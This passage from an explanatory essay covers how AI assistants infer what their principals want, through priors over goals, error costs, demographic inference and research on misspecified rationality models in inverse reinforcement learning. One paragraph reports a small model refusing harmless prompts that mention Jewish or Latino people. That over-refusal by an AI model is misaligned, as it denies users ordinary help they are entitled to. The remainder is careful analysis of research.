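Among 1,000 such principals, 900 want archiving and 100 want deletion. If people who want archiving use these words 20% of the time and people who want deletion use them 60% of the time, the instruction comes from 180 archivers and 60 deleters.

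| What the assistant does | Errors among 180 archivers | Errors among 60 deleters | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likeliest goal, using the measured prior | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Acts on the likeliest goal, using an even prior | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Tosses a coin | 90 | 30 | 120 |

As in the two-key example, the measured prior produces the fewest errors, but they all fall on the minority. An even prior is no fairer here, because everybody says the same words and no path gives the assistant another clue. Changing the prior only changes which group the errors fall on. If the assistant has to act on these words alone, it can give both groups the same error rate only by tossing a coin, which doubles the total number of errors. To do better for both groups, it needs more information, which it can get by asking or by learning about the individual.

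Developers face the same problem with reward models, which they train on people's choices between answers to predict which answers people prefer. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), training one model on everybody's choices is like assuming a single user with average preferences. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the majority's choice matched each user's own. In a dataset of eight simulated users, it matched 93% of the time for one user and 33% for another, which is less often than a coin toss would have.

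### A prior for each person

An assistant that has seen how a principal dealt with old emails before can adjust the population figure to fit that principal. One standard method treats the population figure as a number of imaginary earlier observations. If it counts as ten observations, the assistant starts as though it had seen this principal deal with old emails ten times and delete them once. After one real deletion, the prior for deletion rises to 2/11, or 0.18. If the figure counts as only two observations, the same deletion raises the prior to 0.40. The table shows the posterior after the principal says, "Clear out my old emails."

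| Earlier deletions by this principal | Population figure worth 2 observations | Population figure worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The population figure should count for less when each person treats their old emails more consistently. If most people do the same thing every time, the figure should count for little, and one earlier deletion is enough to change the interpretation. Data from many principals can show how consistent people are. A new principal gets no benefit until the assistant has learned something about them.

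Research on reward models suggests that a little data from a user can noticeably improve predictions of their preferences when the model can also draw on other people's data. With fewer than ten answers from a user, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) scored 10% to 15% higher than a single shared model at predicting which new responses that user would prefer. Training a separate model for each user worked poorly because each model had too little data. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the best method also combined shared and individual information, and it beat separate models by up to 6%. They also found that personalising a model could lower its scores on tests of safety and reasoning by as much as 20%.

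People with unusual goals may benefit least from methods that share information between users. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), these methods need a population whose members differ in the ways that matter for the recommendations. If nobody in the data has wanted emails permanently deleted, the model has little evidence for inferring that goal in a new user.

### Keeping the cost of errors out of the prior

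With the even prior, the posterior probability that the principal wants deletion is 0.75. Deleting emails by mistake is worse than archiving them by mistake, because the principal can still delete archived emails. If a wrong archiving has a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion has a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for deleting and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for archiving. The assistant should therefore archive, even though the principal probably wants deletion. It should delete only if the probability that the principal wants deletion is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

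A designer could produce the same behaviour by putting the caution into the prior. Lowering the prior odds of deletion from 1:1 to 1:10 reduces its posterior probability to 0.23, so an assistant that acts on the most likely goal will also archive. Both designs delete only if the evidence favours deletion by more than 10 to 1, so they make the same choice between archiving and deleting whatever the principal says.

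The two designs behave differently if the assistant can also ask the user. If asking carries a loss of 0.5, the assistant with the even prior asks, because archiving has an expected loss of 0.75. The one with the lowered prior calculates that loss as 0.23, so it archives without asking and is wrong three times in four. The designs also differ if the email program starts keeping copies of deleted emails, so that a wrong deletion is no worse than a wrong archiving. The assistant with the even prior then deletes, while the other continues to archive until somebody changes its prior.

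The tenfold figure is a value judgment about how much lost emails matter compared with clutter. If it is stated as a cost, a principal who never looks at old emails can ask for a lower one. If it is part of the prior, it looks like a factual claim that ten times as many people want archiving as deletion. A count would contradict that claim, and a designer who noticed would not know whether to correct the number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this problem in CLIPS by keeping the costs of the assistant's actions out of its prior over goals.

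### Harmful goals

A designer might want to give harmful goals a low prior. Suppose auditors are about to visit the principal's firm, and the principal asks the assistant to clear out old emails. Most people who ask this before an audit have nothing to hide, but 5% want to destroy evidence of fraud. If helping to destroy evidence carries a loss of 100 and holding back from an innocent request carries a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for going ahead and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for holding back. The assistant should therefore pause and mention the audit.

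Now suppose the designer sets the prior for fraud at 0.1%, either because fraud is wrong or because an assistant ought to think well of its principals. The expected loss from going ahead is then only 0.1, so the assistant deletes the emails. The low prior makes the assistant more likely to help with fraud, even though the designer objects to it.

An assistant that raised its prior for fraud to 60% out of caution would treat the innocent 95% of principals as suspects. With the accurate prior of 5%, it can still pause to ask a question, and it can word that question for a principal it believes is almost certainly honest.

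Refusals alone do not show whether a model overestimates the chance of harm or gives harm too much weight. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 12% of those that referred to Latino people. Either error could produce these refusals. Better data about what such users want would correct the first, but correcting the second requires a different judgment about risk.

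### Guessing from a person's group

An assistant that knows little about a person can use what it knows about similar people. Some recommendation systems do this by grouping people by behaviour. In *Don't Waste It* (2025), researchers sorted users into nine groups by the items they had in common and gave each group its own component of the model. Users in the smaller groups, who had generally received worse recommendations before, gained the most.

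Grouping people by age or ethnicity is more contentious. Suppose 10% of older principals and 30% of younger ones want their old emails deleted. After the same instruction, the posterior probability that the principal wants deletion is 0.25 for an older principal and 0.56 for a younger one. An assistant that acts on the most likely goal will therefore archive the older principal's emails but delete the younger one's.

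Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how language models use demographic information. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each profile included the person's age, education, continent and similar facts. The models then answered 55 of the survey's questions. In five of the seven models, the profiles raised the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own by 0.03 to 0.27. For 55% to 83% of people, depending on the model, these five also gave answers closer to the middle of the person's group than the person's own answers were. Comparing people with other members of their group would give a figure of about 50%.

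Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a good estimator would do it too. Someone who knows only a person's group and wants to minimize average error should answer near the middle of that group. The result mostly shows that even an accurate group prior pulls estimates of individuals toward the group's middle. Qwen2.5-7B did worse than a good estimator would. Profiles lowered its correlation from 0.60 to 0.55, and its answers were still closer to the middle for 69% of people.

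When a simulated conversation replaced the profile, the average share across the seven models fell from 66% to 44%. But answers further from the middle of the group are not necessarily closer to the person. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.58 with no information about the person and 0.61 with a profile, but 0.54 after a conversation about careers and 0.57 after one about investments.

Models can also infer a user's group without a profile. For *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or traits that people associate with particular groups. They trained a simple classifier to predict the user's group from a model's internal activity. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the classifier predicted "Asian" in 99% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7% of those with neutral topics. For some groups,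 the stereotype outweighed what users had said about themselves.

The effect on advice in real conversations seems to be much smaller. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of real conversations between people and chatbots. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the average gap between the most distinct groups was $342, though the gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. On yes-or-no questions, the most distinct groups received different answers to at most two in 50. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did, so a model may respond to what somebody has been chatting about without inferring who they are.

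*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that differences between groups can change in size or even reverse depending on what signals the user's group, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) identifies users' explicit statements about themselves as the main source of differences. None of these experiments compared a model's interpretation of an instruction with what the user meant, so they are indirect evidence about priors over goals.

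### Whether a well-supported guess can wrong somebody

Even an accurate guess can seem objectionable. Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* discusses somebody who believes that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most women who work there are. Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021) distinguishes two claims about such beliefs. Moral encroachment is the claim that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. Doxastic wronging is the claim that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, because people's beliefs about one another are part of their relationships. Basu accepts both. Basu's *Radical moral encroachment* (2019) argues that a belief may need more evidence when the moral stakes are higher, and that these stakes include both the risk of being mistaken and the risk of wronging somebody by believing it.

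Evidentialists reply that only evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* contrasts moral wrongs with failures of reasoning, arguing that someone who commits a fallacy typically wrongs nobody and owes no apology. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that courts should not discount statistical evidence and that it alone can be enough for a criminal conviction.

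What moral encroachment implies for an assistant depends largely on whether the moral standard applies to probabilities or to outright belief. According to *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, the most plausible form of moral encroachment concerns the evidence needed for outright belief. An assistant that gives archiving a probability of 0.75 does not believe outright that the principal wants it. It comes closest to doing so when it stops considering deletion and acts. The severity of possible errors already sets a standard for that step, as when it raised the probability needed for deletion to 0.91. A supporter of moral encroachment can therefore leave the measured prior unchanged and require a higher threshold wherever a mistake would wrong somebody.

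Basu's position is harder to accommodate because it also applies to correct guesses. An older principal who learns that the assistant archived their emails because of their age might object even if they wanted archiving. A designer who agrees with Basu can leave age out of the evidence. If half of all principals are older, the prior for deletion becomes 0.2 for everybody and the posterior 0.43. This estimate is still calibrated across all principals, but it is less informative. The assistant now archives for everyone and is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 36% when it used age. Whether to accept those extra errors is a value judgment, and the designer can state it openly without misreporting how many people want deletion.

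### The case for a measured prior

Supporters of measured priors reply that an assistant cannot do without a prior. An assistant said to go by the words alone still uses an even prior over some list of goals, which leads to 180 errors instead of 60 in the email example. If every prior favours somebody's goals, they argue, the least arbitrary choice is the one that data can correct. Measuring also stops the result from depending on how the designer lists the goals. If 50% of principals want a single archive folder, 30% want yearly folders and 10% want a file, deletion still has a prior of 0.10 and a posterior of 0.25, however finely the designer divides archiving.

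This answers the objection to even priors, but the designer still has to choose which people to count. In the example with age, 10% of older principals, 30% of younger ones and 20% of all principals want deletion, and all three figures are accurate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower group usually gives better predictions if there are enough data. That favours a separate prior for each person, but an assistant has the least data about any one person.

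An assistant's own records can also make a measured prior less accurate. Suppose the assistant archives for all 240 people, and only half of the 60 who wanted deletion complain. The records will show that 12.5% wanted deletion, when the true figure is 25%. If the designer lowers the prior to match, the assistant will become more confident about archiving and less likely to ask. To avoid this, the designer could have the assistant ask a random sample of principals what they meant before it acts, however confident it is.

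## How far a wrong rationality model distorts the inferred goal

More evidence usually corrects a poor prior over goals, but a wrong rationality model is harder to correct because it affects how an assistant interprets every new piece of evidence. If every reasonable model led to nearly the same goal, it would make little practical difference whether choosing one was a value judgment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that designers can manage the errors if a mostly accurate model of behaviour yields a mostly accurate goal. But if a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the goal, they say the problem may be "practically insurmountable", since nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour.

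### Which errors do no harm

A model is misspecified when people don't follow the rule it assumes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which misspecifications are harmless. They imagine an observer with unlimited data who knows exactly how often a person takes each action in every situation. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this behaviour under the assumed rule. The model is robust to another rule if the inferred reward function still agrees with the true one whenever people follow that rule.

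Two reward functions can agree by a weaker or a stricter standard. They meet the weaker one if the same policies are optimal under both, and the stricter one if both rank all policies in the same order. An assistant needs the stricter standard if it may have to choose between suboptimal plans.

The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no error. An observer who makes it takes the actions a person chooses to be the best ones and all others to be worse. If somebody likes tea and coffee equally but always takes tea out of habit, the observer wrongly concludes that they like coffee less. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour would not reveal all their preferences, because someone who always takes tea gives no clue whether they prefer coffee to water.

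The Boltzmann model is much more robust under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove that it correctly identifies the best policies as long as people take the best action in each situation more often than any worse one, and take every action at least occasionally. If somebody chooses tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and water 20%, the observer infers that tea is best, whether or not the person's mistakes follow the exponential formula. The condition fails if a bias makes people choose a worse option most of the time in some situation.

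Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. Suppose tea is worth 2 and coffee 1 to a person who chooses between them at β = 1, and so takes tea 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 5 infers from the same 73% that the values differ by 0.2 instead of 1. Every other difference shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

The theorem assumes that the observer has unlimited observations and can adjust the values to fit them. Neither condition held in the two-key example, where changing β from 1 to 5 changed which key the assistant expected the principal to want. That assistant had seen one choice of path, and its designer had fixed the values of the paths in advance. The theorem therefore offers little assurance for an assistant that has to act on a sentence and a few steps. The scale of the values also matters if the assistant weighs the principal's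 gain against the disruption of stopping to ask.

None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about what people's actions lead to, even under the weaker standard. But both standards require exact agreement, so these results can't be used to tell trivial errors from disastrous ones.

### Small errors and wrong parameters

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward function by its distance from the true one. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the distance is small, an assistant that pursues the inferred reward loses little of the true reward.

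Skalse and Abate first prove that small errors in predicted behaviour can produce the largest possible error in the inferred reward. At β = 1, a person who values tea 0.01 above coffee takes tea 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore confuse the two. Getting the wrong drink would make either person only 0.01 worse off, and Skalse and Abate agree that reward functions so close to zero are not much of a worry. But their theorem also covers reward functions that are large overall, since someone may value both drinks at about 100 and still barely prefer one.

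A small error in the assumed discount rate can lead an assistant to choose the opposite of what the person prefers. Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop on the way, which is worth 1 at the shop and nothing afterwards. At β = 1, the person stops 73% of the time. Each step of delay leaves 90% of a reward's value, but the observer assumes 89%. From the person's choices, the observer can tell that the stop is worth 1 in total. A reward of 1 at the shop would explain this, but so would a reward of 179 at the shop and a loss of 200 one step later, because 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. At the person's real discount rate, those numbers make the stop worth 179 − 0.90 × 200 = −1, so an assistant that used them to plan at that rate would skip the shop.

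| Assumed share of value left after one step | Reward at the shop | Reward one step later | Value of stopping at the assumed rate | Value of stopping at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 17 | −20 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.89 | 179 | −200 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.899 | 1,799 | −2,000 | 1 | −1 |

Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions make a difference, an error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred and true rewards about as far apart as unrelated goals. The offsetting rewards have to grow as the assumed rate gets closer to the true one, but the theorem doesn't limit their size.

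Being wrong about the effects of actions also distorts the inferred goal. Suppose that on ice, somebody who steps right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of two diagonals. Rewards of 1 for each landing place average 1, and so do rewards of −1 for directly right and 2 for each diagonal, so nobody could tell the two sets of rewards apart by watching the person on ice. On dry ground, a step right always lands directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first set and −1 under the second.

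These theorems describe the worst case, so one badly confused pair of reward functions is enough to make a model count as not robust, even if it does well on nearly all the others. In the shop example, a prior that gave a very low probability to a gain of 179 followed by a loss of 200 would lead the observer to the right answer. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the allowed reward functions for this reason, but warn that the true one must remain among them. They also note in their 2023 paper that a wrong discount rate can be harmless if only a single step carries a reward, such as the step that reaches a gem, because the rate then no longer affects which policies are best. Models with a short list of destinations are therefore less exposed than methods that allow any reward function, but only because the designer chose a restricted goal space.

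### When a better model does give a better goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study an observer who uses no prior and picks the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They too begin with a worst case, which applies to continuous actions, such as how hard somebody presses a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

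In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer sees them pick 1. The observer infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact, the person likes low ones but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. A bias like this has to match the observer's data almost perfectly, and they think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

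They then prove a limit on the error for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations the person faces. If a designer reduces this error to a quarter, the upper bound on the typical error in the inferred reward falls by half.

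The number c measures how sharply action probabilities change with the reward. The theorem requires c to be above zero for both the person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small maze where the condition fails because going up is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

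The guarantee can be weak even when the condition holds, because somebody who almost always takes the better option reveals little about how much better it is. For a choice between two options under the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, c is 0.045 if their values may differ by up to 3, so the limit is 44 times the error in the model. If the values may differ by up to 5, c is 0.0066 and the limit is about 300 times the error.

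Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues do not show when to expect it to hold. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical difference between rewards, since rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. Finally, the theorem assumes that the data identify a single reward. This excludes cases like the shop, where very different rewards explain the same choices, so the theorem is compatible with the pessimistic ones.

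Hong and colleagues also simulated people crossing grids of 8 by 4 squares towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a nearer stop worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. Small errors in the rationality model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The observer then had to infer where the pad was, using a series of models that mixed a near-optimal pilot with a growing share of this program. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank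 as the share grew. This is encouraging, but each model in the series moved directly towards the behaviour treated as true. Designers who don't know the true behaviour may improve a model's predictions in one respect and make its inferences worse in another.

### The short-sighted agent

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of a wrong model for biases that psychologists have described. They started from the Bellman equation, which planning programs use to work out the value of a situation:

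value of a situation = highest value, over the available actions, of (reward now + discount × average value of the next situation)

Changing one part of the equation produces a particular bias:

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest value | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann model |
| Chances of each next situation | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Reward now | Feeling losses more strongly than gains |
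| Adding present and future rewards | Caring mainly about the best moment |
| Discount, or number of steps considered | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

The researchers simulated people with each bias in 20 randomly generated environments, as well as in a small grid and a driving task. Each random environment had 64 possible reward functions. They scored each inference by the probability it gave to the true reward function, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. An observer who always assumed the Boltzmann model at β = 10 did far worse than one who knew the person's actual bias, and could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

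For example, their short-sighted agent looks no more than four steps ahead. It heads for a smaller, nearby reward because the larger one is too far away for it to consider. An observer using the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

In a simplified version, the distant reward is worth either 2 more or 2 less than the near one after travel costs, with equal probability. At β = 1, the Boltzmann observer expects a person to choose the near reward 88% of the time if it is better and 12% if it is worse. After one trip to the near reward, the observer assigns a probability of 0.88 to that reward being better, and after three trips, 0.998. The short-sighted agent would have made those trips in either case, so the correct probability is still 0.50, and if the distant reward is better, each trip makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

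A bias can also make behaviour more informative to an observer who models the bias correctly. In the grid, an agent that looked five steps ahead took the nearer reward when it was worth 1 but went on to a larger one, worth 4, when the nearer one was worth nothing. A rational agent went to the larger reward in both cases, so its route revealed nothing about the nearer reward's value. In the random environments, every bias except the one about gains and losses made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias, to an observer who modelled it correctly.

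The driving task gave a similar result. Each simulated driver had one of four sets of preferences, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences. Among drivers who planned three or five steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. The observer knew how far ahead the drivers planned. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the true preferences was 0.50 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.44 for five and 0.25 for seven, which is no better than guessing.

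Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about the reward from perfectly rational behaviour but everything from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 2. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 88% when it is 2, so an observer with enough data can infer the difference.

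The most useful finding for a designer may be that the model of a bias need not be exact. Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than those who assumed the Boltzmann model. The same was true of observers who mistook a limited horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. However, apart from the proofs, all of this evidence comes from simulated people, mostly in very small environments.

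### Mistaking an ordinary action for a lesson

A rationality model can also be wrong about whether someone is trying to communicate. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish a literal person, who just pursues a goal, from a pedagogic one, who acts to teach a robot the goal. In their example, a robot needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

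Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that walking on the grass is allowed and sees somebody take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, the probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, the probability falls to 0. A robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one therefore rules out something that may well be true, while a robot that makes the opposite mistake only draws too weak a conclusion.

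Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the person and the robot share a payoff, a robot that interprets a pedagogic person literally does at least as well as one that interprets a literal person pedagogically. The proof compares both pairs with a literal person and a literal robot. When the robot is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because teaching is meant to help that robot. A literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.

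The test used records of 60 people moving through a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of the three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Participants received two cents per point. One group only had to earn points. The other group also received the points earned by a learner who would see their route, and these participants often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

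As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly. The pedagogic robot did better when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so real teaching must differ from the model. The literal model described 89.7% of the literal participants better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When the researchers simulated a mixture in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

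The pragmatic listener in Rational Speech Act models makes a similar assumption, because it treats what a speaker left unsaid as a clue to what they meant. The speakers in Sikos and colleagues' experiments nearly always used the most informative word, which supports the assumption for simple reference games. When a principal gives instructions carelessly, it is safer to err toward a literal interpretation.

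Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen using an example with two goals and three actions. One action occurs only with the second goal, so seeing it identifies the goal whatever frequency the model assigns to it. A model can therefore predict actions much better by getting that frequency right, without inferring goals any better. In their set of nine observations, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, yet it gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. The difference comes from an action that occurs with both goals. The better predictor correctly makes it equally likely under each, so seeing it leaves the two goals at 50% each. The other model wrongly makes it twice as likely under the second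 goal, which happened to be the true goal in two of the three cases where the action occurred.

### An error relative to a stipulated goal

All of these studies measure error by comparing the inferred reward with a true reward that the researchers set. Chan and colleagues simulated people partly because real participants' reports of what they want may be biased too. Milli and Dragan used real participants but set their rewards by paying them for points. The Lunar Lander players' target was the landing pad.

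Sometimes the stipulation is uncontroversial, as with the players who misjudged gravity and clearly didn't want to crash. In other cases, it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The Boltzmann observer is wrong about the short-sighted agent because Chan and colleagues count the distant reward at its full value and treat the agent's limited horizon as a bias. But a person might behave the same way because they don't care about anything more than four steps away, just as the person at the counter may really want the doughnut. In that case, they want the near reward, and the observer who reached 0.998 after three trips is right.

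## What language models assume about the people who instruct them

The researchers in the last section wrote every rationality model they tested, so they could read its assumptions directly. Most assistants now in use are language models, and nobody has written a prior over goals or a rationality parameter into them. (CLIPS uses a language model only to score how people might phrase a command, and its designers set the rest by hand.) Developers train a language model on a huge body of text and then on people's judgments of its answers. Any assumptions it makes about principals come from that training, and researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

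### When "the model's prior" is a measurable claim

When a principal says, "Clear out my old emails," a language model might archive them because its prior favours archiving, because it expects people who want deletion to use a blunter word, or because a wrong deletion would do more harm. A single answer fits all three explanations, so calling it the result of "the model's prior" here means only that the model tends to archive.

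A researcher can test the claim by checking whether a single prior explains several of the model's answers. Suppose counts of how people phrase such requests show that, as before, people who want deletion are three times as likely as people who want archiving to say "Clear out my old emails", and six times as likely to say "Get rid of my old emails". A model that gives deletion a probability of 0.75 after the first request behaves as if its prior for deletion were 0.5, so it should give 0.86 after the second. If it gives 0.60 instead, the second answer implies a prior of 0.20. The model's estimates of how people use the two phrases may be wrong, and the researcher can check this by asking it how often people with each goal would say them. If the answers still imply different priors when the researcher uses those estimates, the model has no single prior over these goals, and a prior inferred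 from one prompt applies only to that prompt.

Rationality models are easier to test, because a researcher can show a language model a choice that many people have already faced, ask it to predict what they did, and compare its prediction with their actual choices.

### Predicting people's gambles

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a dataset of about 13,000 problems, each a choice between gambles. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. They used the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

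They asked five language models to predict what one participant would choose. To limit costs, they gave Claude 3 Opus only this task, and only with written reasoning. The other four also predicted what share of participants would choose each gamble and made the choice themselves, and they answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues then compared the answers with people's choices and with a simple rule, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (its average payout). These are the correlations for predictions of one participant's choice, after reasoning:

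| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, so they followed it far less closely than GPT-4o had predicted. GPT-4o's predictions still matched people's choices better than the rule did, so its departures from the rule tended to be in the right direction. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

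Predicting one person's choice is a weak test on its own. If 60% of people take the certain $5, the best guess about any one of them is that they take it, so a model can always make this guess without expecting everyone to take the $5. Predicting the share of people who make each choice avoids this problem, and the models showed the same pattern on that task, with slightly lower correlations with the rule. The pattern also held when the models chose for themselves, with a correlation of 0.90 between GPT-4o's choices and the rule.

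Without written reasoning, the models matched neither people nor the rule well. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.60 and with the rule at 0.41. The best description Liu and colleagues found for these answers was a mixture of weighing the probabilities accurately and ignoring them. Reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people slightly, to 0.64, but also raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. After reasoning, the models gave the same answer to a problem every time, whereas people had split between the two gambles.

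This study uses "rational" narrowly, to mean maximizing expected value. Somebody who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents on average, but expected utility theory allows this if the first few dollars matter more to them than the next few. Some of the difference between the models and people may therefore come from people's aversion to risk. A consistent aversion to risk can't explain all of it, because people also take long shots that lose money on average. Whether these choices are called irrational makes no difference to predicting what people do, but it would matter for an assistant that treated every departure from expected value as a mistake and corrected it.

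An assistant with this fault can misread what a principal intends. Suppose a principal buys a refundable ticket for £150 when a non-refundable one costs £100. The refundable ticket costs £135 on average if they have a 10% chance of cancelling and £75 if they have a 50% chance, so it is the better buy only in the second case. Suppose the assistant considers these two cases equally likely and expects 95% of people to buy the ticket with the lower average cost. On seeing the refundable ticket, it gives a probability of 0.95 that the principal has a 50% chance of cancelling, and it might put off booking the hotel. But if 40% of people with a 10% chance of cancelling buy the refundable ticket for peace of mind, the correct probability is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.70.

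### Inferring preferences from other people's choices

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues ran the inference in the other direction. They took 47 choices from an earlier study by Jern and colleagues, in which one person picks a bundle of sweets over other bundles. Participants in that study ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing X over two other sweets together is strong evidence of liking it, while taking X when nothing else was on offer is hardly any evidence. Another group ranked similarly structured choices between electric shocks.

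GPT-4 Turbo could not produce a valid ranking of 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had every model compare all 1,081 pairs of choices and ranked the choices by comparisons won. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. The ranking from a Bayesian observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule correlated at about 0.95 with GPT-4o's and 0.98 with people's. For shocks, where people's inferences departed from the theory, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's and at no more than 0.74 with the Bayesian observer's.

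So a model can match how people interpret one another and still misdescribe how people choose, because people read one another's choices as more rational than they are. The fault is also hard to notice, since people who judge an assistant's interpretations by whether they seem sensible will approve of the ones they would have made themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest treating agreement with human expectations and agreement with human behaviour as separate aims, and training separate models for them. An assistant working out a goal from actions needs agreement with behaviour more, for the same reason that it needs the α of speakers and not of listeners.

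The two experiments are less closely connected than this suggests. Liu and colleagues had no human predictions for the same gambles, so they could not check whether people would have made GPT-4o's errors. They cite an earlier finding that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves, which suggests that people might. A ranking also shows which choices are stronger evidence but not how strong each one is, so observers who assume different values of β could rank the choices in much the same order and still differ in how confident each choice makes them. All five models date from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures may not describe current assistants.

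### How a model chooses for itself

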